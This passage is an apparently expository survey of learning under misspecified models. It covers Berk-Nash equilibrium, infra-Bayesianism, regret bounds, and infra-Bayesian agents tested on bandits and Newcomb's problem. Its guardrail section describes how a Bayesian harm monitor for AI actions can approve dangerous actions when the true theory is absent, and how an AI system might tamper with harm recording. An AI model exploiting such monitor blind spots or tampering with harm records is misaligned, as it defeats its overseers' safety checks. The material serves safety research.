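- If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting hypothesis is a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, or revenue of 100, so the seller wants to switch to 10.
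- If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting hypothesis predicts much higher revenue at the low price, so the seller wants to switch to 2.

In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one of every 36 sales periods on average. The best-fitting hypothesis then predicts the same revenue, 66.7, at both prices, so the seller sees no reason to change. In reality, the seller earns 48 less at a price of 10 than at the other price, and more data will not correct the mistake.

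Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they consider has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if Bayesian players' behavior converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it always converges. The players in their learning model believe that the environment is stationary and ignore how their actions affect others' later play, so the theory doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma opponent above.

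### A safety guarantee that needs the true theory

Bengio and colleagues want to use Bayesian beliefs to block dangerous actions by an AI system. When the system proposes an action, a separate program, called a guardrail, estimates the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. If the guardrail averages over the posterior, it can approve a dangerous action. Suppose the true theory has a posterior weight of 6% and gives an action a 90% chance of harm, while the other theories give it 1%. The average is 6.3%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would let the action through.

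The guardrail estimates harm using the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the acceptable chance of failure. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any kept theory gives. The observations don't have to be independent.

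The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior weight doesn't increase on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the posterior weight ever falls below δw is then at most δ. If it never does, the weight always stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory.

One experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated bandit with 10 levers that explodes if a reward is too high. The rewards depend on a hidden string of 10 bits, so there are 1,024 theories, and the agent starts with equal weights on all of them. To limit the chance of failure to 1%, α must be below about 10^−5. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging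 over the posterior. The truth was always among the theories, so the experiment measured how much reward is lost through caution but not the effect of misspecification.

If the true theory has no prior weight, δw is zero and no value of α satisfies the condition. The guardrail can then fail badly, as in the coin example. Suppose an action causes harm if the next toss lands heads, and the guardrail allows actions whose probability of harm is at most 0.45. Under its two theories, the probability of heads is 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Each theory has prior weight 1/2, and α is 10^−5. If either theory were true, the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates the probability of harm would be at most 1 in 50,000.

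But the coin is fair, so the true probability of harm is 0.5 and the guardrail should always reject the action. After 10,000 tosses, it has discarded the 0.6 theory in about 39% of runs. In those runs it estimates the probability of harm at 0.4 and approves the action. If the tosses continue, it is certain to make this mistake eventually. A posterior that settles can also be wrong, since with the theories 0.4 and 0.7 the guardrail would settle on 0.4 and approve the action permanently.

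Bengio and colleagues also discuss a theory that is wrong about harm itself. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If the recording fails, the data favor the theory about records. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories until the recording fails, and it could prevent the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

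Bengio and colleagues list the need for a single correct theory of everything relevant among the open problems, and suggest that theories covering only part of the world might avoid it. They also plan to estimate the posterior with neural networks, whose errors the bound doesn't cover. With a simplicity prior, enlarging the class until it contains the truth may require a very small α. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior weight of about 10^−301, so a 1% chance of failure requires α to be below about 10^−303. They acknowledge that some simple theories that fit all the data may still treat harmless actions as harmful. With α that small, the guardrail would keep a great many of these theories and might reject almost everything.

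## Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses can leave parts of the world undescribed. For example, a weather model that predicts only what happens after rain can be true even though it leaves out most of the weather. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing the theory in 2020. The podcast AXRP (2021) describes two problems it is meant to solve. The true environment may not be among those the agent can consider, and the environment may simulate what the agent will do later and give the agent better or worse outcomes now based on that simulation.

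In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a credal set, a condition called Knightian uncertainty. It evaluates each policy by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

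### A sequence with predictable and unpredictable bits

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. The bits in even positions are fair coin tosses, and the agent has no idea what produces the bits in odd positions. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which each even bit is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier bits were. The table shows the lowest and highest expected values of several bets, each paying 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

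| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 2 is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bit 3 is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit 3 is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit 1 equals bit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bit 2 equals bit 3 | 0 | 1 |

Bits 1 and 2 match with probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set, because bit 2 is a fair toss whatever bit 1 was. But under some distributions in the set, bit 3 is always the opposite of bit 2.

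A bet that pays 1 if bit 3 is 1 and a bet that pays 1 if bit 3 is 0 each have a lowest expected value of 0, but someone who holds both is certain to receive 1. Lowest expected values therefore don't add up as ordinary expected values do. If a win instead pays 1.2 and a loss costs 1, the agent bets on even bits, where the lowest expected value is 0.1, and declines to bet on odd bits, where it could lose 1 every time.

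A Bayesian has to choose a single distribution for the odd bits, and someone who knows more can exploit this choice. Suppose the Bayesian thinks the answers to two questions are each equally likely to be yes or no. A bet on either question wins 1.1 or loses 1, so it looks favorable. But the person offering the bets knows the answers, can predict the Bayesian's guesses, and whenever possible asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong. The Bayesian is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so the average result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. A credal set can fix the probabilities of the answers and leave open how the question is chosen. Every plan that includes a bet then has a negative worst case, so an infra-Bayesian agent declines to bet.

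### A prior over several sets

An infra-Bayesian agent can consider many credal sets and give each one a prior weight. It values a policy by finding the worst case in each set separately and taking the weighted average. Assuming the worst therefore need not make the agent too cautious to act, because a set that allows a disaster such as a meteor strike affects the average only in proportion to its weight.

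Suppose the agent gives weight 0.95 to a set in which lever A pays 0.6 on average and lever B pays 0.5, and weight 0.05 to a set in which anything can happen. In the second set, the worst case is 0 for both levers. The agent values lever A at 0.57 and lever B at 0.475, so it chooses A, as it would without the second set. A hypothesis that gives every policy the same worst case has no effect on the agent's choice.

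Pessimism can be useful when all of a Bayesian's hypotheses are false. The earlier learner, which considered only 0.4 and 0.6 as probabilities of heads, lost about 490 by betting on a fair coin. If the agent's hypothesis is instead the set of distributions in which the probability of heads on each toss is between 0.4 and 0.6, the truth is in the set. A bet on either face wins 1 or loses 1.1, so its worst-case average is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.1, or −0.26. The agent therefore declines every bet and loses nothing. But if the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the agent misses an average gain of 0.16 per toss, unless it has a narrower set that lets it discover the bias.

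### Why the agent must remember what it didn't see

Bayes' rule ensures that an agent doesn't regret its plans merely because time has passed. If a Bayesian plans to choose lever A after seeing a red light, lever A will still look best once the red light comes on. An agent that has a set of distributions and updates each one separately by Bayes' rule can end up reversing its plans.

Suppose an agent will see a green or a red light. After green, it receives a payment and the game ends. After red, it chooses between a safe lever and a risky one. It considers every mixture of two distributions, P and Q. The worst case is always at P or Q, so we only need to check those two.

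| | Chance of red | Payment after green | Safe lever after red | Risky lever after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Before it sees the light, the agent compares two plans:

- **Safe lever after red:** the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under P and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94 under Q, so the worst case is 0.2.
- **Risky lever after red:** the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under P and 0.9 under Q, so the worst case is 0.3.

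The agent therefore plans to choose the risky lever. Then the light turns red. If the agent updates P and Q separately, the safe lever yields 0.4 under both, and the risky lever yields 0.6 under P and 0 under Q. The worst case is now 0.4 for the safe lever and 0 for the risky one, so the agent abandons its plan, even though it made the plan knowing the light might turn red.

Separate updating leaves out the fact that red was five times as likely under P as under Q. It also leaves out the reward of 1 that the agent would probably have received under Q, which meant Q was never the worst case. Multiplying each distribution by the probability it gave to red fixes only the first problem. The safe lever would then be worth 0.2 under P and 0.04 under Q, and the risky lever 0.3 and 0, so the agent would still switch to the safe lever.

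Kosoy and Appel solve both problems with affine measures. An affine measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor and b is a constant of at least zero, called the offset. If a policy earns reward f, the pair gives it the value

m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the scale factor times the expected value of f. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis in the full theory is a set of such pairs. The agent still uses the lowest value in the set.

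When the agent observes an event, it updates each pair in two steps:

1. It removes from m every outcome that the observation rules out, without rescaling what is left.
2. It adds to b the expected reward that its plan would have earned in those outcomes, weighted by m.

After the red light, P becomes a pair with scale 0.5 and offset 0, and Q becomes a pair with scale 0.1 and offset 0.9. The safe lever is worth 0.2 under P and 0.94 under Q, and the risky lever is worth 0.3 under P and 0.9 under Q. These values are the same as before, so the agent keeps its plan.

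The agent can then rescale the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. Here the lowest values of those two rewards are 0 and 0.5, so it divides by 0.5. The safe lever is then worth 0.4 and the risky lever 0.6, as they would be if the agent were certain of P.

The drawback of this consistency is that the updated hypothesis depends on the rewards the agent would have received after a green light, so the agent's beliefs are no longer separate from its goals. If Q is true, the agent now earns nothing from the risky lever, and the payment it might have received after green does not make up for this. Kosoy defends the rule by arguing that performance guarantees are stated from the agent's initial point of view, so an agent designed to satisfy them should stay consistent with that point of view.

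### Environments that predict the agent

An environment may react to the agent's policy as well as its actions. Suppose a friend perfectly predicts which of two cafés the agent will choose and goes there. The agent earns 1 if it goes to the same café as the friend, 0 if it goes to the other one, and 0.3 if it stays home. If the agent treats the friend's location as unknown, each café has a worst case of 0, so it stays home. But it would earn 1 by going to either café, because the friend would have predicted its choice.

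Kosoy and Appel represent this situation as a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the friend might predict. They add a rule that the agent receives unlimited reward if it ever contradicts the prediction built into its environment.

| Prediction | Agent goes north | Agent goes south | Agent stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |
| South | unlimited | 1 | unlimited |
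| Home | unlimited | unlimited | 0.3 |

The lowest value in each column now occurs where the prediction is right. Going to either café is worth 1 and staying home is worth 0.3, so the agent goes out. Kosoy and Appel call this the Nirvana trick. The agent never receives the unlimited reward, which serves only to keep the worst case from containing a mistaken prediction.

In this form, the trick works only for policies that don't randomize. An agent that tossed a coin to choose a café would contradict every fixed prediction with positive probability, so its expected reward would be infinite. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or a predictor might read it. In later versions, Kosoy gives a contradicted prediction zero probability mass instead of infinite reward. This has the same effect if the agent is minimizing losses,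 because a branch with no mass adds no loss.

The trick also fails when the environment depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose the friend comes to the café only if he predicts that the agent would return a lost wallet, but the agent never finds one. The set contains an environment in which he predicts that the agent would keep the wallet. Nothing the agent does can contradict this prediction, so the agent can't rule out the worst case by being honest. If there were even a 1% chance of finding a wallet, an honest agent would contradict the prediction with positive probability, and the trick would work. Kosoy argues that we shouldn't expect a learning agent to succeed when the chance is zero, because an agent has to be able to discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out.

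### What replaces realizability

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with the assumption that the true environment is consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025) define consistency in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with the hypothesis if, after any history and for any action, it draws the next observation from a distribution in that action's set. The distribution can change from step to step and can depend on what the agent has done.

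This condition is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that can describe the movement of objects with ordinary probabilities but can describe people only with sets of probability distributions. The robot's hypothesis can be true even if the people are far more complicated than the robot.

The assumption can also be satisfied trivially, because the set of all environments always contains the true one. But this hypothesis guarantees only what the agent could earn in the worst case. Suppose the agent can bet that each bit in a sequence will be 1, winning 1.2 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The even bits are fair coin tosses and the odd bits are always 1. The table shows the average winnings per bit that each true hypothesis guarantees.

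| Hypothesis | Guaranteed winnings per bit |
|---|---|
| Anything can happen | 0 |
| Even bits are fair tosses | 0.05 |
| Even bits are fair tosses, and each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Even bits are fair tosses, and odd bits are always 1 | 0.65 |

All four hypotheses are true, and an agent's guarantee depends on the most informative true hypothesis in its class. Two hypotheses can both be true without either containing the other. If the class contains one hypothesis in which even bits are fair and another in which odd bits are 1 at least 80% of the time, the second guarantees 0.38 per bit. The guarantee rises to 0.43 only if the class also contains a hypothesis that combines the two.

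The same is true when the environment contains another agent. If Ann's hypothesis allows Ben to do anything, it is true however complicated Ben is. In matching pennies, where the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, she can guarantee her equilibrium payoff, an average of 0, by tossing a coin that Ben can't see. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most she can guarantee is 1 per round, by always defecting. She can get the 3 per round of mutual cooperation only if her class contains a true hypothesis that connects Ben's behavior to hers.

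Suppose her class contains the hypothesis that Ben cooperates in any round after one in which she cooperated, and that he may do anything after she defects. If she always cooperates, she earns 3 per round after the first. If she always defects, she may earn only 1, and if she alternates, she may average only 2.5. So always cooperating has the best worst case. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, this hypothesis is true, even though it doesn't determine what he does after a defection. A learner with low regret against it must therefore average nearly 3 per round in the long run. The bound for prediction with expert advice doesn't guarantee this, because it takes the opponent's actual moves as given.

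### When an agent can learn which hypothesis holds

A true hypothesis is useful only if the agent can learn to act on it. A policy's regret against a credal set is the best worst-case value that any policy achieves minus the worst-case value of that policy. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), by David Matolcsi, defines a class of hypotheses as learnable if, for each discount factor, there is a single policy for the whole class, such that its average regret against every hypothesis goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

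Some hypothesis classes aren't learnable. Suppose a class contains two hypotheses. Under one, choosing the left lever first gives the highest reward forever and choosing the right lever first gives nothing forever. Under the other, the levers are reversed. Whichever lever the agent chooses first, it may permanently lose all reward. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve it. An opponent who never forgives a defection can be this kind of trap, since an agent that defects once to test the opponent can't undo the consequences.

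Bandits are simpler, because the credal set for each action doesn't depend on the past. Matolcsi shows that every such class of hypotheses is learnable. The agent mostly plays whichever action has had the best average reward so far and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. If the true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.6 from action A, then A's observed average will almost certainly stay close to 0.6 or above in the long run, whatever the environment does. The agent switches away from A only if another action has done better. It therefore earns at least about 0.6, although it may never find out which hypothesis is true.

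Matolcsi also reports a more general theorem by Kosoy. It applies to hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the hypothesis allows the environment to do. The tit-for-tat hypothesis satisfies this condition, because Ann can always change what her last move was by making another one.

### How much the agent loses while learning

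Learnability concerns the long run, while a regret bound limits the agent's loss after a fixed number of rounds, T. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said researchers had done little work on agents that learn by acting in an environment outside their hypothesis class. She has since proved regret bounds for several such cases.

In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) considers a bandit in which each lever has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. In each round, the agent chooses a lever and an adversary chooses a distribution from that lever's set. The regret over T rounds is T times the highest worst-case expected reward of any lever, minus the agent's expected total reward. She gives an algorithm whose regret grows as √T for a class of hypotheses loosely similar to ordinary linear bandits.

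Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems, including ones where the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode at a time. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how the environment behaves and chooses actions that either earn close to the best guaranteed reward or help it distinguish between hypotheses. It produces the estimate with a procedure that imitates a prediction market. A hypothesis closely matches the estimate if its credal set nearly contains the estimated distributions, because a hypothesis with a wide set can be true even if the environment uses only a small part of that set.

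They measure regret against the best worst-case value because the more common benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, can be impossible to approach. They cite an earlier theorem giving a family of problems in which regret against that benchmark grows exponentially with episode length.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow no faster than T^c for some c < 1. For episodes of length H with S states and A actions, regret after T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for the previous bound. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, these formulas give about 0.7 million and 3.7 million. The newer algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar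 bound.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first of these algorithms that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds and the size of the problem. Its regret also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The result has several assumptions:

- The levers and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a known linear function of both.
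- Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the lever to the average outcome. For example, a price might determine the average total sales of two products but leave open how the total is divided between them.
- The equations have a solution for every lever, and the flat surface they define never comes too close to just touching the edge of the outcome ball.

The last assumption ensures that small errors in the equations have small effects. In a circle of radius 1, a line 0.99 from the center has a segment inside the circle that extends 0.14 on either side of its midpoint. Moving the line outward by 0.01 shrinks the segment to a point.

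Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simpler algorithm whose regret grows as T^(2/3). It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes each lever allows, and this estimate starts out very small.

1. If the estimate contains no possible outcome for some lever, the algorithm plays that lever. Otherwise, it plays the lever with the best worst case according to the estimate.
2. It plays the same lever for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
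3. If the average outcome is outside the estimate, it enlarges the estimate to include it.

Because the estimate starts out too small, the worst cases look too good, so the algorithm tries levers that might be valuable. It enlarges the estimate only on the order of ln n times. With a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000 and the regret is on the order of 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't.

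No algorithm can achieve regret much lower than √T on these problems, because they include ordinary linear bandits, for which that lower bound is known. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of their problem are NP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP.

| Source | Problem | Growth of regret with T | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | linear classes of credal sets | √T | no guarantee |
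| Appel and Kosoy | linear classes of credal sets | √T, with a smaller factor for large classes | no |
| Appel and Kosoy | episodes with finitely many states | √T | no |
| Kosoy and Pathak | linear equations on the average outcome | √T | yes |

These bounds can be tested on finite systems. An experimenter could build an environment that follows a known partial rule, let another program decide everything the rule leaves open, and compare the agent's average reward with the value the rule guarantees. A trained network that fell far short would have failed to exploit the rule. If it did better, the other program might have been less adversarial than the rule allowed. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that have been implemented and run.

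None of this solves the grain-of-truth problem in general, which Kosoy and Pathak say is still open despite the progress with reflective oracles.

### Matolcsi's criticisms

Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory but that its guarantees are fairly weak. A regret bound limits the agent's total loss in environments that its hypotheses describe. The agent can still behave foolishly after observations that are unlikely under all its hypotheses or that an adversary would be unwise to produce.

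In one of his examples, the agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1 rather than a 0, and loses 1 whenever it takes action Y rather than X. Its actions don't affect the observations, so it should always choose X. Now suppose the agent has a flaw that makes it choose Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and its hypotheses are all infra-Bayesian bandits. If a hypothesis limits the probability of a 1, the alternating pattern is unlikely to last long. If it doesn't, an adversary would rather produce a 1 every time, making the agent lose 10 per round, than alternate, making it lose an average of 6. The flaw therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's regret, but in a real environment that alternates, the agent would needlessly lose 1 per round forever.

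A richer hypothesis class can rule out this kind of flaw without fully describing the environment. Suppose the observation is 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 in every other round. The agent has a flaw that makes it choose Y whenever it sees this pattern. One of its hypotheses is that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and the others can be anything.

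Under this hypothesis, at most about 66.7% of observations can be 1, so an agent that always chose X would lose at most 6.67 per round. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so the flawed agent would lose 6.08 from the observations and another 1 from its own actions, or 7.08 in total. Its regret against this hypothesis would be at least 0.41 per round. An agent with low regret therefore can't have the flaw, even though none of its hypotheses is about square-free numbers.

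Matolcsi's best-known example concerns an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Suppose touching the stove costs 1 per day, and the agent's best true hypothesis allows everything else in its life to cost up to 10 per day. The agent is then guaranteed to lose no more than about 10 per day. If the rest of its life actually costs 3 per day, the agent could touch the stove every day, lose 4 per day, and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee therefore allows avoidable losses whenever the rest of the agent's life goes better than the worst case.

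He considers adding hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything else, but he doubts that this would work. A limit on the average over every 100 rounds would be false if good and bad periods kept getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would have to depend on its discount factor, and allowing such hypotheses can make the class unlearnable. For example, one might say that the stove burns the agent for half its expected lifetime and then turns things to gold. With a discount factor of 0.999, the expected lifetime is about 1,000 rounds, so the agent would have to burn its hand 500 times to test the hypothesis.

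### Kosoy's replies

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Kosoy objects that the agent would touch the stove to explore, because some hypothesis implies that touching it is sometimes beneficial, and not to celebrate its good luck. She adds that early chemists' experiments may also have looked foolish to others. Matolcsi replies that his agent has already been burned many times, and that it seems odd for a change in the weather to remove the agent's guarantee of avoiding the stove.

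Kosoy concedes that the regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove. But she reasonably expects a natural algorithm to choose a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and follow the best policy for it. Such an algorithm would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis favored doing so.

One stronger requirement she considers is that the agent should converge to a policy that remains best when a little random noise is added to the true hypothesis. But two hypotheses can both be true, and sometimes no policy is best for both. She tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

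Matolcsi also questions whether any class of hypotheses could be detailed enough to give useful guarantees and still fit inside an agent smaller than its environment. Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that such a prior exists. She notes that a simplicity prior with limits on computation almost works, and that deep learning shows simple algorithms can be powerful across many domains. She also suggests that an agent could represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do, and so consider more of them than it could compute in full. The success of deep learning is some evidence that useful priors are computable, but weaker evidence that infra-Bayesian priors are, because a neural network has no explicit credal sets.

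The regret bounds of 2024 to 2026 partly address the concern that the theory had produced few concrete results. They don't solve the stove problem, because they also limit only the total loss. In the efficient case, the hypotheses are linear equations about a single round, which are much less detailed than the description of the world that Matolcsi thinks an agent would need.

### Credal sets in ordinary statistics

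Standard statistical learning theory assumes that training data come from the same distribution as the data a program will later face. Credal learning theory, proposed by Michele Caprio and colleagues in 2024, relaxes this assumption. The learner uses several training sets, possibly from different distributions, to construct a credal set. It assumes that future data will come from some distribution in that set.

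Suppose a program chooses among 1,000 rules for classifying examples, at least one of which makes no mistakes, and picks one that correctly classifies all 1,000 training examples. By the standard bound, with probability at least 95%, the rule's error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/1,000, or about 1%. If the new examples come from another distribution in the credal set, and no two distributions in the set differ by more than 0.05 in the probability of any event, the error rate is at most about 6%. A larger credal set is more likely to contain the true distribution, but it gives a weaker bound.

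Here too, the truth has to be in the set, and a set that contains everything gives no useful guarantee. But the classifier's predictions don't affect which examples it sees next, so it doesn't need to explore and can't fall into a trap. An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which credal set applies while its actions affect what it observes.

Kosoy and Pathak describe a closer parallel in work on classification by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David. In that work, each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for each example, and the learner must guess any label in the true hypothesis's set. Its benchmark is a learner that knows the true hypothesis but not which of the acceptable labels will come up. Kosoy and Pathak also compare their approach with smoothed online learning, in which an adversary must choose distributions that aren't too concentrated on a few outcomes. These distributions form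 a credal set too, but the learner knows the set from the start, and its benchmark is the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is harder to match than the worst-case value used for infra-Bayesian agents.

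## Infra-Bayesian agents run on bandits and Newcomb's problem

The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents come from proofs, few of which show how to store a credal set, update it and choose an action efficiently. In May 2026, Manish Aryal and twelve colleagues published what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so it faces the same choice in every round. They tested it on a bandit with uncertain odds, on Newcomb's problem and on a bandit with a trap.

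### Storing an infinite set as a short list

A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the agent only needs the lowest value that any of them gives. A weighted average of two distributions always has a value between theirs, so the agent can discard the average without changing the lowest value. It keeps only the corners of the set, which Aryal and colleagues call extremal minimal points. If a lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the corners are 0.3 and 0.7, and checking those two is enough to find the lowest value for any bet on the next pull.

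In the program, each corner is an affine measure, the pair of scaled distribution and offset described earlier. The update is linear, so a pair that is the average of two others is still their average after all three are updated. This means no new corners appear, so the agent can update its list one pair at a time.

The program can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture averages them with weights, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture keeps them separate, without weights, and the agent uses whichever gives the lowest value. If one hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other is that it does so with probability 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5 under an equal classical mixture and 0.3 under a Knightian one.

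The list of corners stays short only if the hypotheses are simple. Suppose a single lever's odds can change before every pull, depending on what has happened so far, but always stay between 0.3 and 0.7. Each corner then assigns either 0.3 or 0.7 to every possible history, which gives 128 corners for three pulls and about 10^308 for ten. In a problem without states, a program can avoid this list by finding the worst odds for each pull separately. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is restricted to small hypothesis spaces.

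### Checking the agent against Bayes' rule

With only one pair on the list, an infra-Bayesian agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Suppose the agent observes something that had probability 0.4, and the outcomes now ruled out would have contributed 0.2 to its plan's expected reward. The updated pair has scale 0.4 and offset 0.2, so a plan that a Bayesian would now value at v is worth 0.4v + 0.2. A guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0.2 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 0.6, so rescaling subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.4, which leaves v.

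Aryal and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on four two-lever bandits, with the same hypotheses, uniform prior and random seeds. The agents' choices and regret were identical. The theory implies this result, so the experiment is a check on the code.

### Two levers with uncertain odds

In the first real test, lever 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, chooses both probabilities each round. The worst case is 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2.

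Always pulling lever 2 falls short of the better lever by at most 0.3 per round on average, which happens when the odds are 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2. Always pulling lever 1 can fall short by 0.5, when the odds are 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.8 for lever 2. Over 100 rounds, the largest possible regret is therefore 30 for lever 2 and 50 for lever 1.

The comparison with Bayesian agents is weak. Aryal and colleagues made each Bayesian certain of one corner of the square of possible odds. Lever 1 is better at only one of the four corners, so a Bayesian certain of any of the other three would also always pull lever 2. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the square would pull lever 2 as well, since it then pays 0.6 on average and lever 1 pays 0.5. The test shows that an agent with a bad enough prior can do worse than one with no prior, but not that a sensible Bayesian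 would.

It also doesn't test learning, as they point out. The agent would keep pulling lever 2 even if lever 1 seemed to pay more, because an adversary could make lever 1 look attractive and then lower its odds once the agent switched.

The agent maximizes its worst-case reward, which doesn't always minimize its worst-case regret. Suppose lever 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The agent would pull lever 2 because its minimum is higher, but its regret could reach 0.5 per round, compared with at most 0.2 for always pulling lever 1. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a study of how people learn from signals of unknown quality, uses worst-case regret as its criterion partly because maximizing worst-case reward often leads to learning nothing.

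### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box contains 1 and a filled opaque box contains 10.

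| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 11 | 1 |

The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. The predictor has access to p and an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, where 0.5 is pure guessing. It predicts one box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The opaque box is worth 10q on average, and taking both boxes adds 1 whatever the prediction. The agent's expected reward is therefore

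10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The reward rises with p when 20α is greater than 11, so the agent should always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below. At α = 0.55, every p gives 5.5. With a perfect predictor, taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 1. With Nozick's amounts of a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is an accuracy of 0.5005.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of predictor accuracy. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the whole reward table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared policies with the formula above would choose the same way. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would also take one box. Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems, but this test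 can't distinguish the two agents.

By comparison, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent estimates the value of each action from experience. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Suppose the predictor perfectly predicts the learner's policy, which is currently to take one box 90% of the time. The opaque box is full in 90% of rounds whichever action the learner takes, so taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 10. The learner therefore shifts toward taking both boxes, and the opaque box is full less and less often. The only ratifiable policy is to take both, which earns 1.

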